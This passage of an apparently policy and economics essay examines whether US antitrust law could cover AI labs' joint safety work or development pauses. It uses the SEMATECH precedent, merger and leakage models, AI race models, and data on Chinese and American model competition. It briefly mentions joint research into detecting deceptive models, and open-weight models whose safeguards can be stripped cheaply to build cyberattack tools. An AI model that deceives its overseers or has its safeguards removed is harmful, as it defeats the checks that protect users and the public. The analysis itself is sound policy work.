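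The companies could have learned just as much despite this fall. If two of them had each been spending $10 million on the same experiment, they could pay $5 million each for one experiment and get the same results. Irwin and Klenow thought such sharing was the better explanation. They also found that members' profits rose compared with those of other chip companies, but their data were too noisy to detect an effect on productivity.

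The $300 million figure is not very reliable. The sample included only six of the 14 founding members, and 12 of its 71 companies were not directly involved in making chips. When Flamm and Wang reran the analysis, they found that the published results for spending as a share of sales and as a share of assets had been swapped. One estimate of about one percentage point should have been about a hundredth of a point. Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and five more years of data, but their estimates were still very imprecise. They concluded that SEMATECH seemed to have reduced members' research spending somewhat, and that this could not settle whether it deserved a subsidy.

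Other evidence suggests that at least some members gained. Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production, for about $17 million a year. A 1996 dissertation by John Horrigan, which Flamm and Wang summarize, looked at share prices after SEMATECH announced technical results. Shares rose strongly for members that both made and used chips, such as IBM, but hardly moved for companies that mainly made them, such as Intel. There were also some signs that non-members benefited. But a congressional report covered by Tech Monitor found that only half the members said they were breaking even or seeing a return.

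The best evidence of a benefit from SEMATECH may be that members kept paying after the subsidy ended, and paid more than before, presumably because they thought the work was worth the money. This doesn't show that SEMATECH saved the industry, because a consortium can be useful to its members without changing who leads the world market.

American chipmakers did recover, but other conditions changed at the same time. The dollar fell, which made American chips cheaper abroad. A trade agreement with Japan reduced foreign competition, and memory chips became less important relative to microprocessors. Irwin and Klenow note that these changes may explain most of the turnaround, and that profits began to recover in 1988, which was very soon for research started in late 1987 to have paid off. Japanese companies were also still investing heavily. *A Report to Congress*, by the Advisory Council on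 Federal Participation in SEMATECH, put their spending on new plant and equipment that year at about 60% more than that of their American competitors.

Even a clear success would be weak evidence for antitrust relief, because SEMATECH also received a large subsidy, and none of these studies separates the subsidy's effect from that of the 1984 act.

### Which AI agreements fit the precedent

Shared evaluations fit the 1984 act well. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic sign a contract to develop a test for bioweapons knowledge, run it on each other's unreleased models and compare the results. The act covers both the experimental testing and the exchange of research information. The companies would have to leave out prices and launch dates unless the tests required them. Felstead thinks joint methods for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and shared measures of how well models withstand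 attack would probably qualify. Joint research into detecting deceptive models should qualify for the same reason.

If so, the labs may not need anything more for this kind of work. Just Security argues that they do, because security problems move too fast for formal contracts, and the act's protection applies to companies that make or carry out a contract. This is a real limitation when an engineer at one lab wants to call an engineer at another about an attack in progress. But the labs could sign a general contract in advance, covering the kinds of incident they expect, and notify the agencies of it once. They could still be sued for single damages, which may worry a cautious lawyer.

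Sharing safety work on the SEMATECH model also carries a risk. Duplicated research on chip production is mostly waste, but two labs that test the same model separately may find different faults. If each lab cut its own testing because a joint program existed, the industry could spend less on safety and miss more faults. A joint program would therefore be most useful as an addition to each lab's own tests.

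The 1984 law does not cover agreements on release and pace. An agreement to hold back any model that fails a common test restricts how members supply their products. An agreement to stop training restricts members' other research, and probably their production. The exception for protecting secrets would not cover a release delay meant to prevent distillation, because it applies to other exclusions and not to the one on marketing and supply.

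A joint venture offers a partial way around this, because the act covers limits on the venture's own production, though not limits on production outside it. Several labs could build a frontier model together and jointly decide how slowly to build it, and a court would judge the venture under the rule of reason. But the act would not cover an agreement by the members not to build competing models on their own. Without such an agreement, members could race against the joint project, and it would do little to slow frontier development.

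### Faster then, slower now

The people behind the 1984 act expected it to speed up technology. Wright records that the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division predicted "a quickening of the pace of innovation". Reagan (1983), in *Statement on Proposed Legislation To Improve Industrial Productivity and Competitiveness*, said that joint research should be lawful as long as it did not help companies fix prices or "reduce innovation". Wright includes slower innovation among the harms a court should weigh. In 1992, SEMATECH adopted a plan to shorten the time between generations of chip technology.

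A pacing agreement would do deliberately what Reagan and Wright treated as a danger. Its opponents can also argue more broadly from the same history that antitrust relief has to serve national competitiveness. Relief lets companies cooperate in ways that may harm their customers. In the 1980s, the country was supposed to get stronger companies and better products in return. If American labs pause and Chinese labs don't, customers may be harmed and the American companies may also end up weaker.

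This is a strong argument against citing the 1984 act in favor of a pause, but not all antitrust relief has to promote competitiveness. Congress passed the 2015 cybersecurity exemption to make computer systems safer. In 1984 it had no reason to ask whether chipmakers should slow down, since nobody feared losing control of memory chips. The act's exclusions on production and sales were meant to stop research ventures from becoming cartels. Congress did not consider and reject a safety pause, so a defender of pacing can reasonably say that the question is new.

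Some forms of pacing, such as the staged releases that Just Security describes, might help American companies stay ahead. Suppose a Chinese lab can match an American model five months after its release by distilling it. If American labs limit each new model to trusted partners for the first two months and continue their research, the Chinese lab starts two months later and its lag grows from five months to seven. The argument holds only if Chinese labs catch up mainly through distillation, and it doesn't support a pause in training.

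SEMATECH's later history offers only limited support for pacing. The consortium at first excluded foreign companies but later admitted them, which shows that cooperation with foreign rivals is possible. But those companies joined to share the cost of developing new technology, which they could not do from outside. A Chinese lab would have the opposite incentive with a training pause, because it could gain more on its rivals by staying out.

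A defender of pacing could still borrow the act's design, which limits companies' liability in return for disclosure but doesn't give them immunity. The Schiff–Banks bill would give labs a complete defense for a delay and keep their notice secret. Congress could instead limit plaintiffs to single damages and require the labs to publish the signatories' names and the general terms. Customers would then know about the delay, and a signatory that abused it would still have to pay for the harm.

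Felstead suggests amending the act to cover pauses in development that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review. The labs would then avoid the per se rule, but they could easily lose anyway, because the engineers' case would still be an obstacle to a safety defense. To protect real pauses, Congress would also have to tell courts to count safety as a benefit.

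## When does a firm outside an agreement gain from it?

A firm that stays out of a safety agreement can gain in two ways. It can sell to customers whom the signatories now serve less well, or it can use the signatories' delay to catch up technically. The sales gain depends mainly on how readily customers will switch, and the technical gain depends on how far behind the outsider is and how it learns. Economists have studied such sales gains in mergers and cartels for decades.

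### Why outsiders gain when rivals sell less

In *Losses From Horizontal Merger*, Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983) found that a merger can reduce the merging firms' profit. They used a Cournot model, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. A safety agreement differs from a merger, but both can make a group of competitors supply less while other firms remain free to respond.

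*Horizontal Merger Paradox* (Dunaway 2017) analyzes a market with three identical firms. To put numbers into its formulas, suppose each firm's profit per unit is $12 minus the total number of units sold. When the firms act separately, each sells 3 units at a profit of $3 a unit and earns $9. Then two of them merge. Each extra unit the merged firm sells lowers the price on the combined sales of both former rivals, so it sells 4 units where the pair had sold 6. The third firm responds to the higher price by selling 4 units instead of 3. Profit per unit rises to $4, and each of the two remaining firms earns $16.

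The outsider's profit has risen from $9 to $16, while the merged pair's has fallen from $18 to $16. The merger lowers the pair's profit only because the outsider expands. If the outsider had stayed at 3 units, the merged firm would have sold 4.5 and earned $20.25.

In this model, a merger of *M* firms out of *N* is profitable only if (*N* + 1)² is greater than *M*(*N* − *M* + 2)². With five firms, a merger of four just breaks even and a merger of three loses money. The share of firms that must join is never below 80%, and it rises to about 85% in a market of 20. With three or four firms, all of them must join.

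Labs may accept a loss for the sake of safety, so an agreement to pause doesn't have to meet the 80% rule. But the rule does show how much profit one strong outsider can cost the signers. The rule also depends on firms choosing quantities. If they set prices instead, merging firms generally gain (Davidson and Ferrett 2005, *Mergers in Multidimensional Competition*). In both cases, outsiders gain as long as the merger only reduces competition.

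The vitamin C price-fixing cartel collapsed in 1995, when Chinese producers outside the cartel began using a cheaper manufacturing method and more small firms entered the market, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Collusion Course*. Demand fell at the same time, and the economists who studied the case think the cartel might have survived either the new competition or the fall in demand alone. Customers also had little reason to stay with their old supplier because vitamin C is the same whoever makes it, whereas AI models differ much more.

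### How much of the cut outsiders replace

In the three-firm example, the merged firms sold 2 units fewer and the outsider sold 1 more, so leakage was 50%. To find the figure when products differ, suppose American signatories sell *H* units in total and *m* foreign firms sell *Q* units between them. The foreign firms' products are identical to one another but only partly replace American ones. Let each foreign firm's profit per unit, in dollars, be

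*A* − *Q* − *gH*

where *A* is the profit on the first unit if nobody else sold anything. The number *g* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much American sales push down the foreign price. At 1, customers see no difference between American and foreign products. At 0, American sales have no effect on what foreign firms can charge.

A foreign firm that already sells *q* units earns the going profit on one more unit, but the extra unit also takes about $1 off each of the others. It stops expanding when these are equal, at *q* = *A* − *Q* − *gH*. All *m* firms do the same, so *Q* = *m*(*A* − *Q* − *gH*), which gives

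*Q* = [*m*/(*m* + 1)] × (*A* − *gH*)

If *H* falls by one unit, *Q* therefore rises by *g* × *m*/(*m* + 1). With one foreign firm, the fraction *m*/(*m* + 1) is one half. If American labs sell 100 fewer units, the foreign firm sells 45 more when *g* is 0.9 but only 10 more when *g* is 0.2.

| Number of foreign firms | Leakage if *g* = 0.2 | Leakage if *g* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 4 | 16% | 72% |
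| Very many | Nearly 20% | Nearly 90% |

Leakage rises with the number of foreign firms but never exceeds *g*, so in this model lost sales alone can never cancel the whole cut.

The formula assumes that demand is linear, that firms compete by choosing quantities, and that foreign firms have constant costs and enough computing power to serve new customers. It also assumes that every American competitor joins the agreement and that the signatories keep to their cut whatever happens abroad. A Chinese developer that is short of chips would replace less than the formula predicts. The formula also fits poorly if a developer gives its model away, because that developer isn't choosing its output to earn a profit on each sale. A pause leaves existing models on the market, so the "cut" is the improved service that customers would otherwise have bought, which is harder to count than units. The two values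 of *g* are only illustrations, since the real one depends on how closely Chinese and American products compete.

Units sold are also a poor measure of danger. If the foreign product is riskier than the American one it replaces, an agreement could do harm even with partial leakage. Each foreign unit would have to be more than 2.2 times as dangerous as the American unit at 45% leakage, and more than ten times as dangerous at 10%.

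Climate policy has the same difficulty, because a factory that pays for its emissions can lose sales to one abroad that doesn't, and emissions then rise there. Studies of the European Union's carbon market have mostly found little or no such leakage, though the EU made it less likely by giving free permits to industries exposed to foreign competition. Even if a fifth of the cut had leaked, the other four fifths would still have reduced the world's emissions. The comparison suits harms that add up across users, such as fraud, but it is much less reassuring about a catastrophe that a single careless developer could cause.

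### Racing for capability

Theories about races are more relevant to that kind of danger. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and sales are not part of the model. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

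A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the other teams get 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. Suppose each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety a little is more likely to win, but a disaster is also more likely if it does. When these effects balance, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*) for *n* teams, or zero if μ is at least *en*. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, the probability is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If every team knows every other team's capability, the probabilities are 67% and 83%.

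As an exception, adding teams can lower the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams in the race. If capability matters a great deal (μ = 5) and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. When capability matters less (μ = 1), the same increase in teams raises the probability from 56% to 72%.

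In most newer models, more competitors mean more danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed and less on safety. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off.

The 2013 model can also show when an outsider would want to exploit others' caution. Suppose all the American labs agree to full safety, a level of 1, and everyone knows that the best of them is 0.6 ahead of a foreign team in capability. The foreign team can win only by cutting its own safety below 0.4, so its AI would have less than a 40% chance of working. If it lets the Americans win, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward them, so it gains by racing only if *e* is greater than 0.6. More generally, an outsider gains only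 if its enmity is greater than the signatories' lead. A hostile team close behind is therefore a serious problem for the signatories, but a team that is far behind, or that could accept an American success, has little reason to take the risk.

The model has only one round, so it can't show a lead shrinking during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a follower that advances both through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy as it gets closer. In Gan's example, a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. Gan took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and fitted the catch-up model to them, so they illustrate the mechanism but are not evidence of how fast a real developer would catch up. The catch-up time also depends heavily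 on computing power, and a follower with as much as the leader would need only 4.4 months.

An outsider may also choose not to race, because a disaster could ruin it too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each speed up or pause, where a disaster would permanently end the profits of both. When the danger is low, both race. When it is moderate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. When it is high enough, racing is no longer a stable outcome, because a firm would do better to slow down even if its rival didn't. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China as well as to companies.

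The free-rider objection usually assumes that outsiders will keep developing AI. Whether they do depends partly on how dangerous they think it is, and a Chinese lab that thinks the risk is small doesn't have that reason to stop. Secrecy also makes restraint harder, because firms that can hide new capabilities until they deploy them can build a larger lead before their rivals notice.

### American outsiders

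The outsider in these models can be foreign or domestic. An American lab that refuses to sign probably sells a closer substitute than a Chinese lab does, and it may be nearer to the frontier.

Suppose one American lab and one foreign firm both stay out of an agreement, and customers see no difference between the American outsider's product and the signatories'. The same linear model then gives these results for every 100 units that the signatories cut:

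| Similarity of foreign products | American outsider adds | Foreign firm adds |
|---|---|---|
| *g* = 0.2 | 49 units | 5 units |
| *g* = 0.9 | 37 units | 28 units |

The foreign firm gains less than it did as the only outsider because the American outsider has already taken many of the customers. In this model, the American outsider gains more than the foreign firm unless the foreign product is also a perfect substitute.

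*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how an incomplete agreement could affect a capability race. It considers three labs that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning the market, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. At first, each lab spends 50% of its computing power on this research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab almost stops, the other two cut back only to 35%, and the probability falls to 57%. If a rule makes all three almost stop, it falls to 6%. One lab's restraint achieves only about 27% of the reduction in risk that the common rule does.

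The percentages depend on a pessimistic scenario and on Gan's assumption that racing labs use half their computing power this way. If winning the market is worth less than Gan assumes, the other labs may respond to a rival's small slowdown by speeding up. Whether or not they do, one lab's restraint is a weak substitute for an agreement that covers all of them.

An American firm outside the agreement could also help foreign developers. If it keeps advancing and its ideas still spread, Chinese developers can keep copying them while the signatories pause. An antitrust exemption wouldn't prevent this, but a law requiring the pause could.

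Even a lab that intends to stop may free-ride for a while. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that learn only after a delay that a competitor has stopped. Each would like to stop second, so that it can keep advancing until it is sure the other has stopped. If the delay is long enough, both may race forever. A shorter delay usually helps, but it also means a firm loses less by waiting, which can discourage firms from stopping early when they trust each other only moderately. An agreement with a common start date and independent inspectors would reduce the reward for waiting.

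A signatory may also become less careful if an outsider overtakes it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who fell behind in a simplified AI race chose unsafe development more often. The participants were people playing a game, not companies with boards and investors, but the result supports the worry that an agreement with a large gap in its membership won't last long.

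### When outsiders lose

In the cases so far, the signatories have only held back. A safety agreement can also make them better at what they do, and outsiders may then lose by staying out. Davidson and Ferrett study two merging firms that pool their research. Each firm can use some of the other's discoveries to lower its own production costs, and how much it can use depends on how similar their production methods are.

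After the merger, the two firms compete less with each other, which helps outsiders under quantity competition, as in the three-firm example. But their lower costs also let them charge less, which hurts outsiders. If the two firms can use little of each other's research, outsiders gain and the merging firms lose. If they can use a moderate amount, everyone gains. If they can use a lot, the merging firms gain, while outsiders lose sales and cut their own research.

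Safety knowledge could work in a similar way. If OpenAI and Anthropic shared a reliable method for catching deceptive models, each might finish testing sooner and release with fewer failures. A competitor without the method would have to develop its own or risk releasing a deceptive model. In Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), firms may delay entering a market so that they can learn from their rivals' experiments. If signatories keep what they learn to themselves, an outsider gains much less by waiting.

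The comparison with a merger is imperfect because merged firms have no reason to hide their results from each other. BP and the oil company ARCO made this argument for their own merger, which regulators approved in 2000. They said that they had failed to pool what they knew about a large Alaskan oil field despite more than 20 years of contracts. AI labs that remain competitors might also hold back their best methods, even if an agreement required them to share.

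Signatories could also gain from being more trusted. A hospital or bank that can't judge a model's safety might pay more for one that had passed a demanding common test, and less for an untested one. In the leakage formula, this would lower *A*, the starting value of the foreign product. Foreign firms would sell less than before the agreement if *A* fell by more than *g* times the signatories' cut. After a cut of 10 units, *A* would have to fall by more than $2 a unit if *g* is 0.2, or more than $9 if *g* is 0.9. So trust could easily outweigh leakage when the products are poor substitutes, but probably not when they are close ones. An outsider could also regain buyers' trust by taking the same test, unless the signatories barred it from doing so.

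Signatories that care about safety have a reason to let outsiders benefit. If they publish a better method for controlling models, they give up a competitive advantage, and a Chinese lab gets the method without paying for the research. But the method may prevent an accident at that lab that would have harmed everyone. This kind of free-riding is worth encouraging, provided the method doesn't also help the lab build more capable models.

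## Do Chinese and American AI products compete for the same customers?

Chinese and American models compete strongly for cheap, high-volume work and for customers who want to run a model themselves. So far they compete only weakly for buyers of the most capable models, for American consumers and for government work. The similarity between foreign and American products, *g* in the leakage formula, therefore varies across the market, and signatories to a safety agreement would lose more sales in some parts of it than in others.

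### Why the usage figures disagree

The most quoted figures come from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers use many companies' models through one account. It counts tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In the week of November 23–29, 2026, the seven Chinese models in its top ten handled 65.8% of all tokens on the platform, and the three American models handled 7.3% (刘 2026, *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍*). One DeepSeek model accounted for nearly 40%.

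The lead disappears if we count requests instead of tokens. In the following week, four Chinese companies received 43.9% of text requests and four American companies received 46.9% (刘, 2026, *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一*). A coding agent that reads a whole program uses far more tokens than someone asking a short question, but each request counts once.

OpenRouter also covers a small and unusual part of the market. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) notes that OpenRouter's data exclude developers' own services, cloud platforms, models on customers' own machines, and consumer apps. OpenRouter is much more useful to a developer looking for the cheapest model than to a company that has a contract with Anthropic.

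Spending data from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, give a very different impression. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian reports in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* that only 6.4% of its AI-buying customers pay for model-serving platforms, up from 4.5% in January. This is Ramp's best proxy for the use of open and Chinese models. Kharazian thinks true adoption is probably lower, because those platforms also sell closed models. But the proxy misses companies that download a model and run it themselves, so it could be too high or too low.

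A third source is a September survey of 400 American corporate decision-makers for Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. In that survey, Chinese models took 89% of American companies' spending on open models, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi had 61%, DeepSeek 15% and Zhipu's GLM 11%, while Meta's Llama, the leading Western open model, had 7%.

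Open models are a small part of American companies' token use, though. The survey report put their share at 19%, or about 2,900 trillion tokens a month, at an average price of 13 cents per million. That comes to roughly $380 million a month, compared with about $8.7 billion for closed models, which average 70 cents per million. On these figures, open models account for about 4% of American companies' spending on tokens, and Chinese models for a little less. OpenRouter's worldwide traffic in late November, scaled up to a month, was only about 7% of the tokens that American companies were using in September.

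A Chinese model may handle most of the tokens on one platform and still take very little revenue from American labs.

### The most capable coding and agent models

Customers who want the best model still buy an American one. In late November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, the top Chinese model, 11th on its intelligence index, 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2.

Spending on coding is a better measure of competition than token counts, because low prices don't inflate it. On OpenRouter in mid-November, Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of this spending and Kimi K3.1 Pro took 10.1%, more than any model from Google or OpenAI, according to *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (刘, 2026). DeepSeek's most popular model took 5.2%. Developers who shop around are evidently willing to use Chinese models for fairly demanding work.

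A score on a general index may also overstate how well American labs are protected from Chinese competition. The legal technology company Harvey used to customize closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In August it announced a model built on Kimi K3 that beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks, according to *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026). Harvey chose the tasks, but it moved to a Chinese model even though the lawyers it serves are among the customers who can best afford a premium one.

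Most customers who find the best models too expensive seem to choose a cheaper model from the same American lab or another one. Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic in the summer, and Kharazian concluded that businesses would not pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one was good enough. Frontier models' share of tokens then fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45%, as some companies made standard models the default for their staff. Kharazian found that Chinese and open models did not cause the drop.

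### Cheap access in large volumes

Price matters most for routine work, such as sorting support tickets or extracting data from documents. Zhipu charges 15 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens for GLM-5.3-Flash. Park, writing for Forkast News, compares DeepSeek V4 Flash, at 14 cents per million input tokens, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at $5. That 36-fold difference exaggerates the saving for a customer who could use a cheaper American model instead of GPT-5.5. The averages in the Menlo survey report differ about fivefold and are closer to what companies pay, though they too mix models of different quality.

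American companies have moved much of this work to Chinese models on OpenRouter. Park cites a CNBC investigation that found Chinese models processed 4.5% of American companies' tokens there in the first half of 2025 and at least 30% in every week since early February 2026. The share reached a record 58% in mid-July, according to Fortune (2026).

Much of this was new work. In one week of late November 2025, OpenRouter handled a total of 7.18 trillion tokens. A year later, three American models alone handled 19.21 trillion in a week, so American use grew even as the American share fell sharply. Without a cheap alternative, some of the new traffic to Chinese models might have gone to American ones, but many of the tasks may be worth doing only at a few cents per million tokens.

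An analysis of OpenRouter data, *State of AI* (2026), suggests that buyers respond only weakly to price. It plotted each model's price against its use and found an almost flat line, with closed models used for high-value tasks and open models for high-volume work. But this comparison can't show how many customers would switch, because the expensive models are also the better ones. That would require evidence of what customers do when one model's price rises, or its quality stops improving, while its competitors continue as before.

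The low prices may last, although the House investigation described below found leading Chinese developers sustaining heavy losses with state support, which suggests that their prices could rise when the support ends. DeepSeek lost 715 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, but Nolan cites a report that its business of selling model access had a gross margin of 82.9%. Its prices therefore more than covered the cost of serving customers, and the losses presumably came largely from research and training.

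### Models that customers run themselves

A company that downloads an open-weight model can adapt it to its own data and keep that data on servers it controls. Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their best models this way, so in this segment a Chinese model competes with American ones partly by offering features the American models lack.

The most detailed evidence comes from a November 20, 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). After a seven-month investigation that drew on company documents and classified briefings, they concluded that American companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best models, and that no American open-weight model offers the same combination.

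They examined three companies, whose answers IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarizes:

- **Airbnb** runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- **DoorDash** had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. It estimated that replacing one of them, embedded in a larger system, would take six months, but said it could leave most of the others almost immediately.
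- **Anysphere**, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the original.

The chairs called these cases "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Three companies chosen for investigation can't show how common the practice is. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, so spending data miss this kind of use. Some of the spending that the Menlo survey report attributes to Chinese models probably goes to the American firms that host them.

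The chairs compare Chinese models with Huawei's telecom equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion program to remove. DoorDash's answers only partly support that comparison, because a customer that can replace most of its models almost immediately isn't locked in the way a rural phone company was. But such a customer could switch to Qwen just as quickly if American models stopped improving.

Some customers have already moved from American models. Thomson Reuters used Claude for document review before building its own model for the task on Qwen, and its technology chief said that companies don't need ever-larger models to get useful results. But such moves require engineers. Only 10% of AI developers in Menlo's survey did post-training (further training of a finished model for a particular use), and 91% of those relied on outside partners. Specialists that make customization easier could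 considerably increase the number of companies that do it.

For some dangers, the customers who matter are criminals, who can use a Chinese model even if few businesses do. In September an American lab reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. Anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. Even a Chinese model with a tiny market share may therefore defeat an agreement meant to keep such tools out of circulation.

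### Consumer chatbots

Public data on consumer apps are limited. Fortune (2026) gives estimates for Kimi in the week after K3's release in July: more than 930,000 downloads worldwide, including about 86,000 in the United States, nearly five times the US figure for the week before. But downloads don't measure regular use, and the week after such a well-known release is not typical.

Habit and distribution discourage American consumers from switching to Chinese chatbots, even though changing apps takes only a minute. Google can put Gemini in front of people who already use its search engine and phones, an advantage no Chinese developer has in the United States. Low prices also help Chinese developers less when American companies offer free versions of their chatbots. A Chinese app could still become popular quickly if it offered something clearly better, but the evidence so far doesn't suggest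 that Americans treat Kimi or DeepSeek as a regular alternative to ChatGPT.

### Government work

Chinese and American AI products come closest to having separate markets among military and intelligence customers. The House chairs cite two military projects that no American lab could have competed for. A July tender for a People's Liberation Army cyber training center required DeepSeek, and another project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet.

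The boundary is less complete in the United States because a contractor may use a product that contains a Chinese model. The chairs want to bar such models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They also propose an "AI bill of materials" that would list a product's models for buyers, and Composer 2 shows why a ban would need something like it.

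Such rules would reduce leakage from a safety agreement, since customers barred from using Chinese models couldn't switch to them during a pause. They would also help the American labs commercially. OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned Washington about powerful open-weight models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* notes that companies selling closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. The labs' safety argument may be right, but they would have less reason to worry about Chinese products if customers didn't want them.

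### Amodei's remark at Davos

Amodei said in January 2026 that Anthropic's only real competitors for business customers were Google and OpenAI, and that it had "almost never lost a deal to a Chinese model", according to a summary by Stellar Moments. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reports that he also called such sales "crazy" in the interview, which he gave to Bloomberg's editor-in-chief at the World Economic Forum in Davos.

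The spending data mostly support him. In July, 43.5% of Ramp's business customers paid for Anthropic's products and 39.7% paid for OpenAI's. Anthropic gained more that month than any other lab. Kharazian wrote that the growth of open models had not yet reduced spending on either company. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) repeated that business adoption of Chinese open models lagged behind adoption of closed models.

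But Anthropic could lose work to Chinese models without its sales staff recording a lost deal. An engineer who downloads Qwen may never ask Anthropic for a quote, and Thomson Reuters could move document review off Claude and remain an Anthropic customer. The remark also predates most of the growth in American companies' use of Chinese models on OpenRouter.

Amodei was probably right about large contracts for the best models at the start of the year. His remark doesn't show how many of those customers would have stayed if Claude had stopped improving for six months, because Anthropic has kept releasing better models.

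### Barriers around the home markets

American labs sell little in China, so a pause would put few sales there at risk. China's 2023 rules require generative AI services offered to the public to follow its content controls. Services that can influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and the authorities can block foreign services that don't comply. China also blocks ChatGPT on the mainland.

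American labs also restrict who can use their products. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China, and OpenAI began blocking developers there in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from unsupported countries such as China. A Chinese-owned software company in Singapore can't officially buy Claude, but it can still choose between OpenAI, Google and Chinese developers.

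China's home market is large enough to support its developers without American customers. *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, published by the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, puts Chinese use at 140 trillion tokens, apparently a day, when Chinese models were handling about one trillion a day on OpenRouter. Much of China's domestic demand would continue whatever American labs agreed to do.

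Barriers largely shield Chinese developers from American competition at home, but Americans can freely download Chinese models. In August, Moonshot was negotiating to have Microsoft, Amazon and Google host Kimi K3 for up to 30% of the revenue. If such deals go through, American companies could buy a Chinese model from the cloud provider they already use, which would remove another practical obstacle to switching.

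### Third countries

Chinese and American companies can usually both sell outside their home markets, and price probably matters more in poorer countries. Both governments want to win these customers. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House report. The Trump administration promotes exports of American AI, and Anthropic warned in its May paper that cheap, subsidized Chinese models could be adopted widely enough around the world to make up for being less capable.

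Evidence on which country's products are winning is much weaker than the rhetoric. About nine in ten Kimi downloads in the week after K3's release were outside the United States, but the published estimate doesn't separate China from other countries. Chinese models accounted for more than 60% of all OpenRouter traffic in August, close to their 58% share among American companies in July. The similar shares suggest that developers abroad who shop around choose much as Americans do, but OpenRouter's data doesn't cover developers who buy directly from OpenAI or run Qwen on their own machines.

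Washington's brief export controls on Fable 5 also gave foreign customers a reason to distrust American supply. A bank in Brazil or a ministry in Indonesia might prefer a somewhat weaker model on its own servers to a better one that Washington can switch off. A pause agreed among American labs would be less abrupt, because existing models would stay available, but it could strengthen the impression that American suppliers put other considerations ahead of their customers.

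Chinese supply isn't guaranteed either. Some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese labs seemed to be keeping their best models proprietary. A customer can keep using a model it has already downloaded but may not get the next one. If Beijing did restrict access, foreign buyers would have fewer alternatives during an American pause, and leakage would fall.

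### Which customers a pause would affect

Since a pause would cost customers only future improvements, the signatories should worry most about the customers who are waiting for them.

Chinese and American models substitute for each other most readily in bulk work and when customers run the models themselves. But a company that is content with Qwen for sorting support tickets doesn't need the next Claude model, so a pause in frontier training would give it little reason to switch. American labs would lose more of this business if the agreement also stopped them from releasing cheaper models, since they would then fall behind on price.

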